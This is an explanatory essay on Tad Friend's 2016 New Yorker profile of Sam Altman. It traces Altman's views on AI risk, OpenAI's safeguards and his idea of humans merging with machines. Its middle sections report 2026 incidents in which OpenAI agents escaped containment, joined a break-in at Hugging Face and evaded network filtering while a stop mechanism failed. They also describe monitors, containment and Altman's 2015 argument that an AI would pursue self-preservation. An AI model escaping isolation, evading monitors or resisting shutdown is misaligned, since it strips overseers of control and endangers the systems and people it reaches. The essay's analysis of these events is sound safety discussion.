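# Tad Friend's 2016 New Yorker profile of Sam Altman and its vision of AI

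## What was the profile, and what was OpenAI when it appeared?

The New Yorker published a long profile of Sam Altman by staff writer Tad Friend in its issue of October 10, 2016. Altman was 31 and ran Y Combinator (YC), a Silicon Valley programme that funds and trains young companies. He was also co-chair of OpenAI, a ten-month-old nonprofit research laboratory. He talked to Friend about the dangers of AI, people merging with machines, his own preparations for disaster and who should control AI. In 2019 he left YC to run OpenAI full time, and its chatbot ChatGPT later made him famous. The profile therefore records what he thought, or at least what he was willing to say, before he had much power to act on it.

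The profile filled 13 magazine pages. It was titled "Adding a Zero" in print and "Sam Altman's Manifest Destiny" online, according to Lashinsky's (2016) Fortune column, *Why Y Combinator Sam Altman Is Silicon Valley in a Bottle*. A subtitle, included in getAbstract's *Sam Altman's Manifest Destiny*, was a question about whether the head of YC was fixing the world or trying to take over Silicon Valley. This account takes the profile's contents from articles that quote or describe it.

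### Altman and Y Combinator

Altman grew up in St. Louis, studied computer science at Stanford for two years and dropped out in 2005 to start Loopt, a location-sharing app that joined YC's first batch of companies. He sold it in 2012 for roughly $43 million, according to Fortune in 2023. Its venture capitalists apparently lost money, since Enterprise's *The guy refounding one of the world's greatest accelerators* (2016), a digest of the profile in an Egyptian business newsletter, mentions a negative return for them. In February 2014 Paul Graham, YC's co-founder, chose Altman, then 28, to succeed him. Graham explained in *Sam Altman for President* (2014) that YC needed to grow and that he was not the best person to grow it.

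YC gave a young company $120,000 and three months of close work with its partners in exchange for 7% of the company, which valued the whole at about $1.7 million. Altman (2017), in *2017 YC Annual Letter*, described two rounds a year with about 125 companies in each. He counted 1,470 companies funded by the start of 2017, of which Airbnb, Dropbox and Stripe were the best known. According to Friend's figures, as Enterprise quotes them, a 2012 study of similar programmes in North America found that almost half had never produced a startup that went on to raise venture funding, while YC had eleven graduates worth at least a billion dollars each. Altman told Friend that he had deliberately "refounded" YC, and the plan was to go from a few hundred companies a year to a thousand and then to ten thousand.

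The profile dealt with AI partly because of OpenAI's organisational link to Y Combinator (YC). YC had a nonprofit arm, YC Research, for problems that in Altman's view did not suit a startup, and his 2017 letter lists OpenAI as one of its five groups. The others worked on basic income, new cities, universal healthcare and new ways for people to learn. YC Research ran some groups itself and paid for others outside, and Altman did not specify which kind OpenAI was. Y Combinator's *Sam Altman on How to Build the Future* (2016), which came out two weeks before the profile, introduced him as president of YC and co-chairman of OpenAI.

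The profile also describes Altman's ambition, at least as Graham saw it. A critical 2023 essay in The New Atlantis quotes Graham telling Friend that Altman was pushing forward "curing cancer, fusion, supersonic airliners, A.I." Graham went on: "I think his goal is to make the whole future." AI is one of several large projects in that list, and it comes last. Graham was describing a man he had picked and supported, and Altman may not have put it that way himself. Enterprise's editors passed the remark on with the comment that the startup Kool-Aid was particularly sweet.

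### OpenAI as its founders announced it

Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever announced OpenAI on December 11, 2015, as a nonprofit research company that would try to develop AI to benefit humanity as a whole, with no need to earn a financial return (OpenAI, 2015). Altman and Elon Musk were its co-chairs. Sutskever, a specialist in machine learning, directed the research, and Brockman, who came from the payments company Stripe, was chief technology officer. The donors, who together had committed $1 billion, were Altman, Brockman, Musk, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, YC's co-founder Jessica Livingston, Amazon Web Services, the Indian technology firm Infosys, and YC Research. Brockman and Sutskever expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of that money in the next few years, so the pledge is a poor guide to the laboratory's budget.

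They argued that AI systems in 2015 were impressive but narrow, and that researchers would keep removing the limits until, in the extreme case, machines matched people on virtually every intellectual task. No one could predict when that would happen. Those machines might do enormous good, or enormous damage if someone built or used them incorrectly. When such machines came within reach, it would matter that a leading laboratory could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest, and a nonprofit would be freer to do that because it had no shareholders.

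The founders were less absolute about openness than the name OpenAI suggests. They said they would "strongly" encourage researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, which left room for a researcher or the laboratory to hold something back. They committed more firmly to sharing any patents with the world. In the mission statement it filed with the US tax authority for 2016, which Willison reproduced from the public record, OpenAI expressed a broader wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way".

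One sentence of the announcement exists in two versions. On OpenAI's website the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The copy that Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, posted for the Future of Life Institute on the day of the launch ends differently: "as is possible safely". So does the one in Durusau (2015), in *Introducing OpenAI [Name Surprise*, a blog post from late the same evening, and so does the quotation in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI*, from the following day. Futurism's *Elon Musk Helps Launch OpenAI, Non-Profit Dedicated to Artificial Intelligence* has the shorter ending, but in a paraphrase, which cannot settle the matter. Three independent copies from the first two days make it very likely that the announcement originally had the longer one. OpenAI's page has no note about the difference. It is a difference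 of substance, since the longer version makes safety a limit on how widely to spread AI and the shorter one sets no such limit. (OpenAI's later removal of "safely" from its mission statement, which Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported, is a separate matter and concerns another document.)

All this seemed remote at the time. MIT Technology Review's reporter had spent that week at the main machine-learning conference, in Montreal, where researchers were starting to discuss long-term dangers. The reporter found little to worry about in the technical papers and thought that reaching even "toddler-like levels of intelligence" seemed to require much more work.

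Two terms for future AI come up throughout the story. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The 2015 announcement uses "human-level AI" to mean much the same thing. By the time OpenAI had 60 full-time researchers and engineers, while it was still a nonprofit, it had adopted the term AGI and made building AGI safely its mission. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. People use these terms loosely. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026), for example, describes superintelligence as software that can outperform humans at all kinds of tasks, which would cover much of what other people call AGI.

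### How readers took the profile in 2016

Lashinsky took about two weeks to finish reading the profile. He called it remarkable, dense and "a delightful read", and highly recommended it to anyone who wanted to understand Silicon Valley. He also found it "maddening" that a magazine would spend so many words on a socially awkward 31-year-old futurist. He thought Altman's ideas, which Altman delivered "without a trace of irony", made the Valley both fascinating and tedious.

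SFist, a San Francisco news site, was more plainly critical. Its writer saw Altman in the profile as "a slightly stilted savant" who sometimes overlooked other people and the present moment. The writer also called OpenAI's mission "vague" and thought Altman and Musk were indirectly flattering themselves by worrying that their own creations might destroy the world. This criticism has some merit, because a founder who warns that his product could end civilisation is also telling investors and recruits how powerful it will be. But that concerns his motives, and the warning could be correct whatever they were.

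Within days the profile was also used against Altman in a political dispute. Thiel, a part-time partner at YC and a donor to OpenAI, had decided to give $1.25 million to Donald Trump's presidential campaign, and Ellen Pao's group Project Include broke off relations with YC over it. Altman repeatedly said he opposed Trump, but he refused to drop Thiel, arguing that YC should not fire people for supporting a major party's nominee. The Intercept's *When the Genius Men of Silicon Valley Suddenly Don't Seem So Smart* (2016) attacked that reasoning. It added in brackets a "cynical explanation" of Altman's motives, a damaging joke based on the profile's report that his backup plan in a pandemic was to fly with Thiel to Thiel's house in New Zealand.

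This coverage barely mentioned OpenAI. SFist gave it a couple of sentences. Lashinsky, Enterprise and The Intercept did not mention it by name, and neither did Business Insider, whose article was about how Altman and his friends expected the world to end. In October 2016, the press covered Altman as the head of YC.

Altman told a group of startup people, with Friend listening, that he prepared for survival, and he listed guns, gold and gas masks among his supplies. When Business Insider wrote to ask him about this, he replied that such things appealed to "little boy survival fantasies", that he did it for fun and that he never expected to use them. The two statements are compatible, but a reader of the first alone would probably think him more frightened than a reader of both would. A profile can establish what a person chose to say and in what company, but it is weaker evidence of how much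 he meant it, and weaker still of what his company was going to do. When Altman told Friend that OpenAI was looking for a way to let much of the world elect a governance board, he was a co-chair describing an idea to a reporter, and it did not bind anyone at OpenAI. The laboratory's announcements, filings and later actions are better evidence of its commitments.

Altman's exact words, where they survive, are more reliable than summaries of them, because retellings have added errors. SFist quotes Altman naming "A.I. that attacks us" and nuclear war over scarce resources as two separate scenarios. Fortune's 2023 article combined them into one, in which AI uprisings drive nations to fight over resources. Business Insider wrote that the AI would first become sentient, which is not in the quotation.

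### The stipend

Lashinsky's example of an idea both fascinating and tedious was Altman's proposal to give every human a stipend once robots were doing all the work, which would free "that one person in a million who can create the next Apple". This is an odd argument for a basic income, and typical of a startup investor. Most advocates start from the people who would otherwise go without, but this argument rests on the rare founder whom the money would free. Altman was at least willing to test the idea, and by early 2017 YC Research was running a pilot in Oakland on the effects of unconditional monthly cash, with a larger study to follow.

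Altman returned to the idea in March 2021 in an essay, "Moore's Law for Everything". He now started from the prediction that software would do more and more of people's work, power would shift from labour to capital, and most people would end up worse off without new policy (Altman, 2021). His remedy was to tax companies and land and share out the proceeds. According to CNBC's report, excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman*, this would give every adult in the United States $13,500 a year, perhaps within ten years. At a seminar the next year, Altman summed up the principle as "Make everybody an owner" (GovAI, *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI*, 2022). William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, liked the aim but doubted the mechanics, because people would move their money into whatever the tax did not reach, such as gold, art and yachts.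 Altman answered that a company's share price at least makes its value easy to tax. He had already told the audience to take his technological predictions seriously but to assume that his economic ones were "probably bad".

OpenAI itself took up the theme in April 2026. Its *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* includes a shift of taxation towards capital and a Public Wealth Fund, a national investment fund that would give all citizens a direct share in growth from AI. It also includes cash support, one of several kinds of help that would expand automatically when disruption from AI passed a set threshold. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the list as "intentionally early and exploratory", and Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age Is a Policymercial* criticizes the fund's mechanisms as vague. The 2016 stipend was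 for every human, but both later versions are limited to a single country.

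## What dangers did Altman see, and did OpenAI adopt the safeguards he proposed?

Altman listed preparing for survival among his hobbies and explained that his friends, when drunk, talked about how the world would end. In the passage that SFist reproduces, he first described the danger of a lethal synthetic virus. A Dutch laboratory had made the H5N1 bird flu far more contagious about five years earlier, and he thought that the chance of someone releasing a lethal synthetic virus in the next twenty years was now "nonzero". The "other most popular scenarios" were AI that attacks people and nations fighting with nuclear weapons over scarce resources.

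Besides the guns, gold and gas masks, he had potassium iodide, antibiotics, batteries, water and a big patch of land in Big Sur, on the California coast, that he could fly to. The New Zealand plan was only for a pandemic. Altman told Business Insider that he was planning for a small "tail risk", an unlikely event with very bad consequences. That is a reasonable way to think about a few boxes of supplies, which cost a rich man almost nothing. But "most popular" referred to his friends' conversation, so it is weak evidence of how he ranked the three dangers himself, which he had done the year before.

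### The argument of 2015

In early 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman published two blog posts titled "Machine intelligence", one on why people should fear it and the other on what to do about it. He called superhuman machine intelligence, his term for superintelligence, "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He recommended the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject, and his own argument is close to Bostrom's.

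A superintelligence might wipe people out without hating them, while pursuing some other goal, since most goals "could make use of resources currently being used by humans". Altman compared this to people washing their hands without any ill will towards the bacteria.

He then explained why such a system might act to protect itself. Developers usually give a program a "fitness function", a measure of success that it is designed to increase. Somebody would probably try "survive and reproduce" as the fitness function eventually. But even a program with a different goal would often achieve that goal better by staying in operation, so self-preservation would be a useful subgoal, and the program might benefit from a world without humans. Altman had learned as a student in Stanford's AI laboratory that programs often satisfy their fitness functions in ways nobody predicted.

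Finally, Altman thought superintelligence might arrive with little warning. He wrote that computing power and human-written programs were improving exponentially, and that software that improved itself would add a second exponential. Progress could look slow "and then all of a sudden go vertical". It could also be so gradual that people barely noticed. He would not say whether superintelligence was ten or a hundred years away, because nobody understood human intelligence well enough to know how much was missing. Researchers might be completely off track, or "one algorithm away". He called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to accept the danger but assume that it was far off.

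The claim about speed is probably the weakest part of Altman's argument. He gave no data for it, and he conceded that in forty years researchers had made little progress on the problems that seemed really hard, such as learning and creativity. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on it, since a superintelligence with the wrong goal would be dangerous even if it arrived slowly, though people would have longer to notice and correct the mistake. A bigger gap is that Altman explained how an AI could come to have a goal that conflicts with human survival but did not show that this was likely. He nevertheless wrote that the good outcome was "not the default case", which needs more support than he gave it.

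### What guns and gas masks were good for

In the same post, Altman said he thought an engineered virus with a long incubation period and a high mortality rate was more certain to happen than a disaster caused by AI. But he thought a superintelligence could kill every human being, which the virus was unlikely to do.

His supplies fit the virus and the nuclear war fairly well. Remote land, water and gas masks would help someone who had to avoid other people for months. Antibiotics treat the bacterial infections that can follow a viral illness, though not the virus itself. Potassium iodide protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine in fallout, and guns and gold would be useful if the police and banks stopped working. These supplies would help only in a disaster that left survivors and eventually passed.

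Altman's survival supplies and land in Big Sur would be useless against the AI he described in his 2015 posts. A system that takes over resources for its own purposes has no reason to leave Big Sur alone, and it would not die out on its own as an epidemic does. The supplies would be more useful against the first serious dangers, which Altman expected to come from people and AI working together, for example to wreak havoc on financial markets or air traffic control. Someone with water, batteries and gold would get through that better than his neighbours. Altman's answers to autonomous AI, the danger he ranked highest, were regulation, a laboratory of his own and, in the longer run, some form of merging with the machines.

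### The safeguards he wanted

In the second post, Altman called on the US government, and all others, to regulate the development of superintelligence. He wrote that the United States would need a new agency for this because the government had "broken all trust" with the technology industry. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without having to disclose how. Beyond some checkpoint, the regulator could require developers to work only on air-gapped computers, which have no connection to any network. It could also require human intervention before each new iteration of self-improving software, and outside review of parts of the code. The first superintelligence would have to follow strict operating rules: do no harm to humanity, detect rival systems under development and otherwise have no effect on the world. Altman thanked several people for reading drafts,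 "especially" Dario Amodei, who now runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

He thought these measures might catch accidental errors but little else, since "humans will always be the weak link". He was thinking of the "AI-in-a-box" experiments, role-plays in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk another into letting it out.

Altman proposed rules for a government to impose on everyone, so OpenAI broke no promise by working without them. But the lab, which he co-chaired and later ran, could have adopted most of them on its own.

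### Offline development

OpenAI made its main move towards offline development in the summer of 2026, after its models had escaped isolation. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had taken part in a July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the company had reduced the models' safeguards to test the full extent of their hacking abilities. According to this account, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Because the agents defeated technical barriers, they did not need the human weak link that had worried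 Altman in 2015.

OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Such runs had evidently been ordinary practice. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stronger isolation and disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI's largest planned run remained on hold. The reasons were the break-in and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had required safeguards during development, not just before release, for any model at a Critical level. This requirement is much like the checkpoint Altman had proposed ten years earlier.

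A month later, on September 20, another model got out of a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the internal research model found a gap in the environment's network filtering and that the mechanism for stopping it failed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described new arrangements under which frontier training runs without live internet access, the company's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

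Having no live internet access is a weaker condition than an air gap. The difference could matter, because the September model got through a hole in a filter, and an air-gapped computer has no connection to filter. Still, OpenAI has come closer to adopting the air gap than any other safeguard in the 2015 posts.

### Human approval of self-improvement

Altman had pictured a program that rewrites itself version by version, with a person approving each round. Self-improvement has so far been messier, since researchers use today's models to help build the next ones and there is no obvious point at which to ask permission. Altman's 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from an AI that updates its own code with no one involved. By September 2026 OpenAI was publicly describing how AI sped up its own AI research. *OpenAI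 details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was at the same time asking companies to slow down voluntarily and calling for mandatory safety rules. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, summarising Pachocki's essay in *An Alien Mind* (2026), wrote that Pachocki expects recursive self-improvement in a few years and thinks no one is prepared for the consequences.

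OpenAI requires people to review a model and decide whether to proceed before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. Within a training run, it relies on automated monitors, which it estimates add roughly 20% to the computation needed for whatever they monitor. When the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is weaker than what Altman proposed, because people can interrupt a run but don't have to approve each step, so any step the monitors don't flag goes ahead.

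OpenAI wants to go further. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a "safety case", a comprehensive argument from evidence like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. For now OpenAI treats safety cases as "an aspirational north star". Two weeks earlier, however, in an interview published as Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman had argued that OpenAI should not train or deploy models without a credible safety case. If he meant a full safety case, OpenAI could not yet meet his standard.

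Altman has also looked forward to handing other decisions to AI. In October 2025 he told the economist Tyler Cowen, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, that he would be ashamed if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive, and he wondered how to make that happen sooner. A human board could still veto training runs under such an executive, but the ambition fits awkwardly with his 2015 rule.

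### Outside review

Under the 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommended safeguards, OpenAI's leadership could accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversaw the decisions. Outsiders gained a larger role in November 2026, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The four organisations are to have a secure place to work on site, where they will evaluate the alignment of OpenAI's models (whether they behave as intended), its safeguards and its monitoring. This is arguably better than the code review Altman had suggested, because a modern model's behaviour comes mostly from its training, and a reviewer could read all the code without learning what the model will do.

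Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, had also agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31.

A dispute over three dismissals bears on how well such review can work. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", saying an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reports that the three reject that account and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three also feared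 that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what information was involved. But assessors depend on employees who will talk to them frankly, and employees who believe Korbak's version will be more careful. OpenAI's protocols for the new assessments provide for discussions with employees.

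### The regulator

The new American agency that Altman proposed does not exist. OpenAI has instead adapted its practices to laws that others wrote. In May 2026, it published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026). The framework covers loss of control among other risks. The company also asks governments to strengthen the public institutions that evaluate models before release.

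The idea that companies should show regulators their latest capabilities has been partly and informally put into practice. In July 2026 Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during discussions with the Trump administration before releasing its newest models. He did not say what the changes were (Smillie, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S. officials*), so outsiders cannot judge whether the process made the models safer.

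OpenAI has moved furthest from Altman's proposal that governments require the first superintelligence to have almost no effect on the world. Altman described a plan close to the opposite in 2025, when he told Cowen that OpenAI would "put a really great superintelligence in the hands of everybody" and connect it to all their services. His reason was that he wanted everyone to share in the benefits.

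### OpenAI's defence and its critics

OpenAI argues that it has tightened its controls despite the setbacks to its research. The company wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a significant number of research jobs still needed permission to resume. OpenAI also held back its largest training run, which a company that cared only about winning would not have done. It has published accounts of its failures, and Altman wants other companies to report and investigate serious accidents more openly too.

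Critics can reply that the strictest controls came after the accidents they were meant to prevent, and that the stop mechanism failed in September, after OpenAI had spent weeks hardening its systems. Mowshowitz is alarmed by Astra's lack of "monitorability", meaning that people cannot reliably follow what the model is doing and why. This would weaken the monitoring OpenAI now relies on. Others doubt the company's sincerity about regulation. Fortune reported in April 2026 that critics called OpenAI's policy ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

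OpenAI's controls do seem much stronger than they were in June 2026, as the company says. That doesn't show they are strong enough for the models it is building, and most of the public evidence on that question comes from OpenAI. The embedded assessors' published findings will be more useful than another company announcement.

### How Altman's tone changed

As OpenAI grew, Altman still acknowledged the risk but sounded less alarmed. In 2023 he told an ABC interviewer that he was "a little bit scared" of what his company was making. She asked whether he would push a button to stop AI if there were a 5% chance that it would end the world, and he said he would push one to slow it down. That May he signed a one-sentence public statement, quoted in The New Atlantis, calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He had listed the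 same three dangers in 2016.

By 2025 he was mostly optimistic. *The Gentle Singularity* still listed solving alignment as the first thing to do, but Altman expected life through the coming changes to feel "impressive but manageable". In 2015 he had thought progress might suddenly go vertical. Now he described it as "one smooth curve" that only looks vertical to people facing forward. He also had a competitive reason to keep going, though the laboratories he worried about could give the same one. Fortune (2025) reported his view that AI was a race, and that if OpenAI did not move quickly, people who cared less about the social consequences might decide how it turned out.

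That autumn, Altman told Cowen about a danger he found scarier than misuse or a deliberate takeover. If the whole world talks to one model, and the model keeps learning from those conversations, it might "accidentally" take over by subtly persuading everyone of something. Cowen replied that, in his experience as a teacher, people are hard to persuade. As in the 2015 argument, the AI would be indifferent to people, but in this case it would not kill them. Altman also favored only modest oversight. He thought most systems needed none, and that an agent able to copy itself across the internet and empty bank accounts "maybe" needed some.

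The break-in of July 2026 changed Altman's tone again. He called it OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call, and in August he admitted to TIME that the company had made "some missteps", according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026). In early September he warned that the next models would be "sobering for everybody" and said he expected progress on alignment and safety to set OpenAI's pace from then on. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* pointed out that four days later he was enthusiastically describing new opportunities for startups. He had also softened the warning itself, telling Axios (2026), "I don't want to go too doomer here," and adding that things had gone better than people expected. That is probably true, but the 2015 argument was about systems far more capable than people, and a good record with weaker ones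 does little to answer it.

On November 30, 2026, Altman came closer to that argument than he had in years. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. They also thought that even a perfectly aligned AI might be impossible to control if it was vastly beyond human understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved. In the meantime, they wrote, it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

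## What did Altman mean by humans merging with machines?

In 2016 Altman told Friend, "The merge has begun," meaning that people and AI had already started to become one. He called the merge "our best scenario" and said that without it there would be conflict, in which "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us". He said he would love the "full-on-crazy version", uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* (2026) quotes most of this passage. Altman also said people had to "level up" because their descendants would "either conquer the galaxy or extinguish consciousness in the universe forever". He ended that remark with "What a time to be alive!", which Torres (2026) quotes in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, an essay in The Nation.

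Altman had been more tentative the year before. The last item on the list of regulations in his 2015 "Machine intelligence" posts was a long-term framework for living safely alongside superintelligence, and the most optimistic version he could think of was "the human/machine merge". He put the phrase in quotation marks and added that nobody had to work it out that day. By 2016 he was describing the merge as already under way, mostly, it seems, because he was counting more things as a merge.

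### Four meanings of one word

Altman wrote in a 2017 essay, *The Merge*, that the process had begun a few years earlier, since phones determined what people did, social media feeds how they felt and search engines what they thought. It could go further if people plugged electrodes into their brains, or they might all become "really close friends with a chatbot". Together with uploading, that makes four kinds of merge, and they differ so much that it matters which one is supposed to prevent a conflict.

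Phones and feeds influence people without giving them any say over the programs in return. Altman had experienced this himself, and admitted in the essay that he had become extremely addicted to the internet and was angry and unhappy more often. Phones and feeds were his main evidence that the merge had begun, but eight years later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he used social media feeds as his example of misaligned AI, since they exploit what people want now at the expense of what they want in the long run.

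Friendship with a chatbot would help only if the chatbot cared about its friends and acted accordingly, and getting an AI to do that is the alignment problem. If only the humans felt affection, that might make things worse, given Altman's later worry about a model that accidentally persuades the whole world of something. He may have been wrong when he wrote in 2025 that people "don't care very much about machines", since Torres cites a survey in which 72% of American teenagers used AI for companionship.

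Electrodes are more promising. A fast link between brain and computer could let people give an AI clearer instructions and perhaps follow more of what it was doing, which would help them stay in charge for longer. But the AI would still have its own goals. If the link could also send signals into the brain, an AI with bad goals would have a new way to pursue them.

Only uploading would make people the same kind of thing as the AI. An uploaded mind could presumably run faster or copy itself, so it might keep up. But being the same kind of thing would not guarantee peace, since humans are all one species and have always fought each other. In 2015 Altman suggested that machine intelligence might help people work out how to upload themselves. If that takes a superintelligence, people will have to live safely beside one before they can upload, but merging was supposed to provide that safety.

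### The argument of 2017

The essay is short and informal, but it contains an argument that one can set out in steps:

1. Unless humanity destroys itself first, someone will build superhuman AI.
2. Humans and this AI will both want to be the dominant species, and only one of them can be.
3. Two species in that position will come into conflict.
4. Humans and AI should therefore become "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else".

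Altman based his claim that superhuman AI is coming on a general rule that science eventually does whatever the laws of physics allow. The rule is plausible over a long enough period, but it doesn't establish when superhuman AI will arrive, and people have some choice about the timing. Altman now seems to agree that people have a choice, since his November 2026 statement with Brockman treated never building superintelligence as an option.

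The idea that an AI will want to dominate is weaker than Altman's 2015 argument about resources. Animals compete for territory and food because they evolved to, whereas an AI's goals come from its training. The resource argument explains how an AI could come into conflict with people without having any ambition. It also makes a merge look less promising, because an AI that is indifferent to people has no reason to join them.

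Alex Hudson pointed out the main difficulty with Altman's merge in a reply on his blog in December 2017, writing that it "assumes the machines will want to bring us with them". Machines that wanted to would already care about people, so there would be no conflict for the merge to prevent, and it is hard to see how anyone would force machines that didn't want to. Altman obscured this difficulty by telling Friend that the only outcomes without a merge were enslaving the AI or being enslaved by it. He left out an AI that helps people willingly, which is what OpenAI says it is trying to build.

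One reading of Altman answers the objection. People would not need the AI's consent if they improved their own minds while AI was still weak enough to control, and kept improving them fast enough to stay in control. "Level up humans" sounds like this plan. The plan depends on speed, and Altman thought in 2017 that AI was speeding up, with computing power and the number of clever people working on it both growing exponentially.

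Hudson also denied that the merge had begun. He argued that using a tool is not merging with it, or else the merge "has already started in crows". He would look instead for technical progress without human involvement, such as software that discovers new materials or designs its own manufacturing methods. His point about tools is good, but his alternative signs are odd, because machines that make discoveries without people would show that they were leaving people behind, which is the outcome Altman wanted a merge to avoid.

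### The brain-preservation deposit

MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is "100 percent fatal"* (2018) reported that Altman was one of 25 people who had put down a refundable $10,000 to join a waiting list at a company called Nectome. The company had no service to sell yet, and it proposed only to preserve brains, which future scientists would have to upload. Torres overstates this by saying that Altman signed up with Nectome to have his brain "uploaded" when he dies.

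The founders planned to connect a terminally ill customer, under general anaesthetic, to a heart-lung machine and pump embalming chemicals into the arteries of the neck. This would kill the customer, but the brain had to be fresh, and they believed California's assisted-dying law would permit the procedure. Their technique had preserved a pig's brain so well that every synapse (the junction between nerve cells) was visible under an electron microscope. But nobody had shown that memories survive in dead tissue, or knew how much detail a simulation would need.

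Altman, then 32, told the magazine, "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud," and was fairly sure that this would be possible in his lifetime. Ken Hayworth, a neuroscientist who believes in uploading and whose foundation had given the technique a prize, thought that mapping a brain's connections might be possible in 100 years. Michael Hendricks, a neuroscientist at McGill University, had called the promise of resurrection an "abjectly false hope". After the article appeared, the MIT Media Lab ended its contract with Nectome, according to *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup* (Korosec, 2018).

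A refundable deposit is weak evidence of belief, particularly from the president of Y Combinator, which had funded Nectome and stood to gain from the publicity. Altman's statement to the magazine is stronger evidence that he meant what he had told Friend about uploading. But a preserved brain would not help prevent a war between humans and AI, because it can do nothing until someone or something chooses to revive it.

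### Who would merge, and would they still be human?

Torres, a philosopher who studies human extinction, agrees with Altman that the merge has begun and is appalled by it. Torres asked a class of 350 students whether they knew of anyone in the class who had used a chatbot to write an entire assignment. Two-thirds raised their hands, though many of them could have been thinking of the same student. Torres objects to technology that would turn people into something else, but not to pacemakers or cochlear implants, which improve human lives as they are.

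Torres first argues that the billionaires who own the machines would never let the masses join them in merging. This is a guess about motives, and Altman has said the opposite. In 2025 he called it "critically important" to distribute access to superintelligence widely, and a Truthdig essay by Torres quotes him telling The New Yorker in 2026 that he wants the "insane sci-fi future" to come true "for all of us". Torres has a better point about ownership, which doesn't depend on anyone's greed. An uploaded person would live on a computer that belonged to someone, and the owner could switch it off. Wide access to a chatbot would not protect uploaded people from that, or from the immortal rulers Torres imagines in the Truthdig essay, who torture digital prisoners for ever.

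It is unclear whether uploading would save humanity or replace it. Uploaded minds would have no bodies and would not age, and Torres expects them to share memories so freely that they would merge into a hive mind, though this is speculation. Torres concludes that they would be a new species, and that Altman wants humanity to escape extinction by going extinct. Apart from the hive mind, the argument depends on whether a copy of a mind is still the same person, which philosophers have not settled. Altman talks as though he would survive uploading, while MIT Technology Review described the result as someone "a lot like you, though not exactly you". But Altman's 2017 claim that humans would be the first species to "design our own descendants" fits Torres's reading, because descendants usually outlive their ancestors.

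Torres overstates Altman's view in writing that Altman expects people who don't merge to be enslaved and then eliminated, and that this is his best case. Altman predicted enslavement if there was no merge at all, and he thought the AI might be the one enslaved. By 2025 he was describing a much milder change, writing that "the merge happens slowly" and that some people would probably decide to "plug in", while many would choose to live much as they did before. His plan for a good outcome did not include the merge. A merge that most people can decline would not prevent a war between species, so he had either stopped expecting the war or found another way to avoid it.

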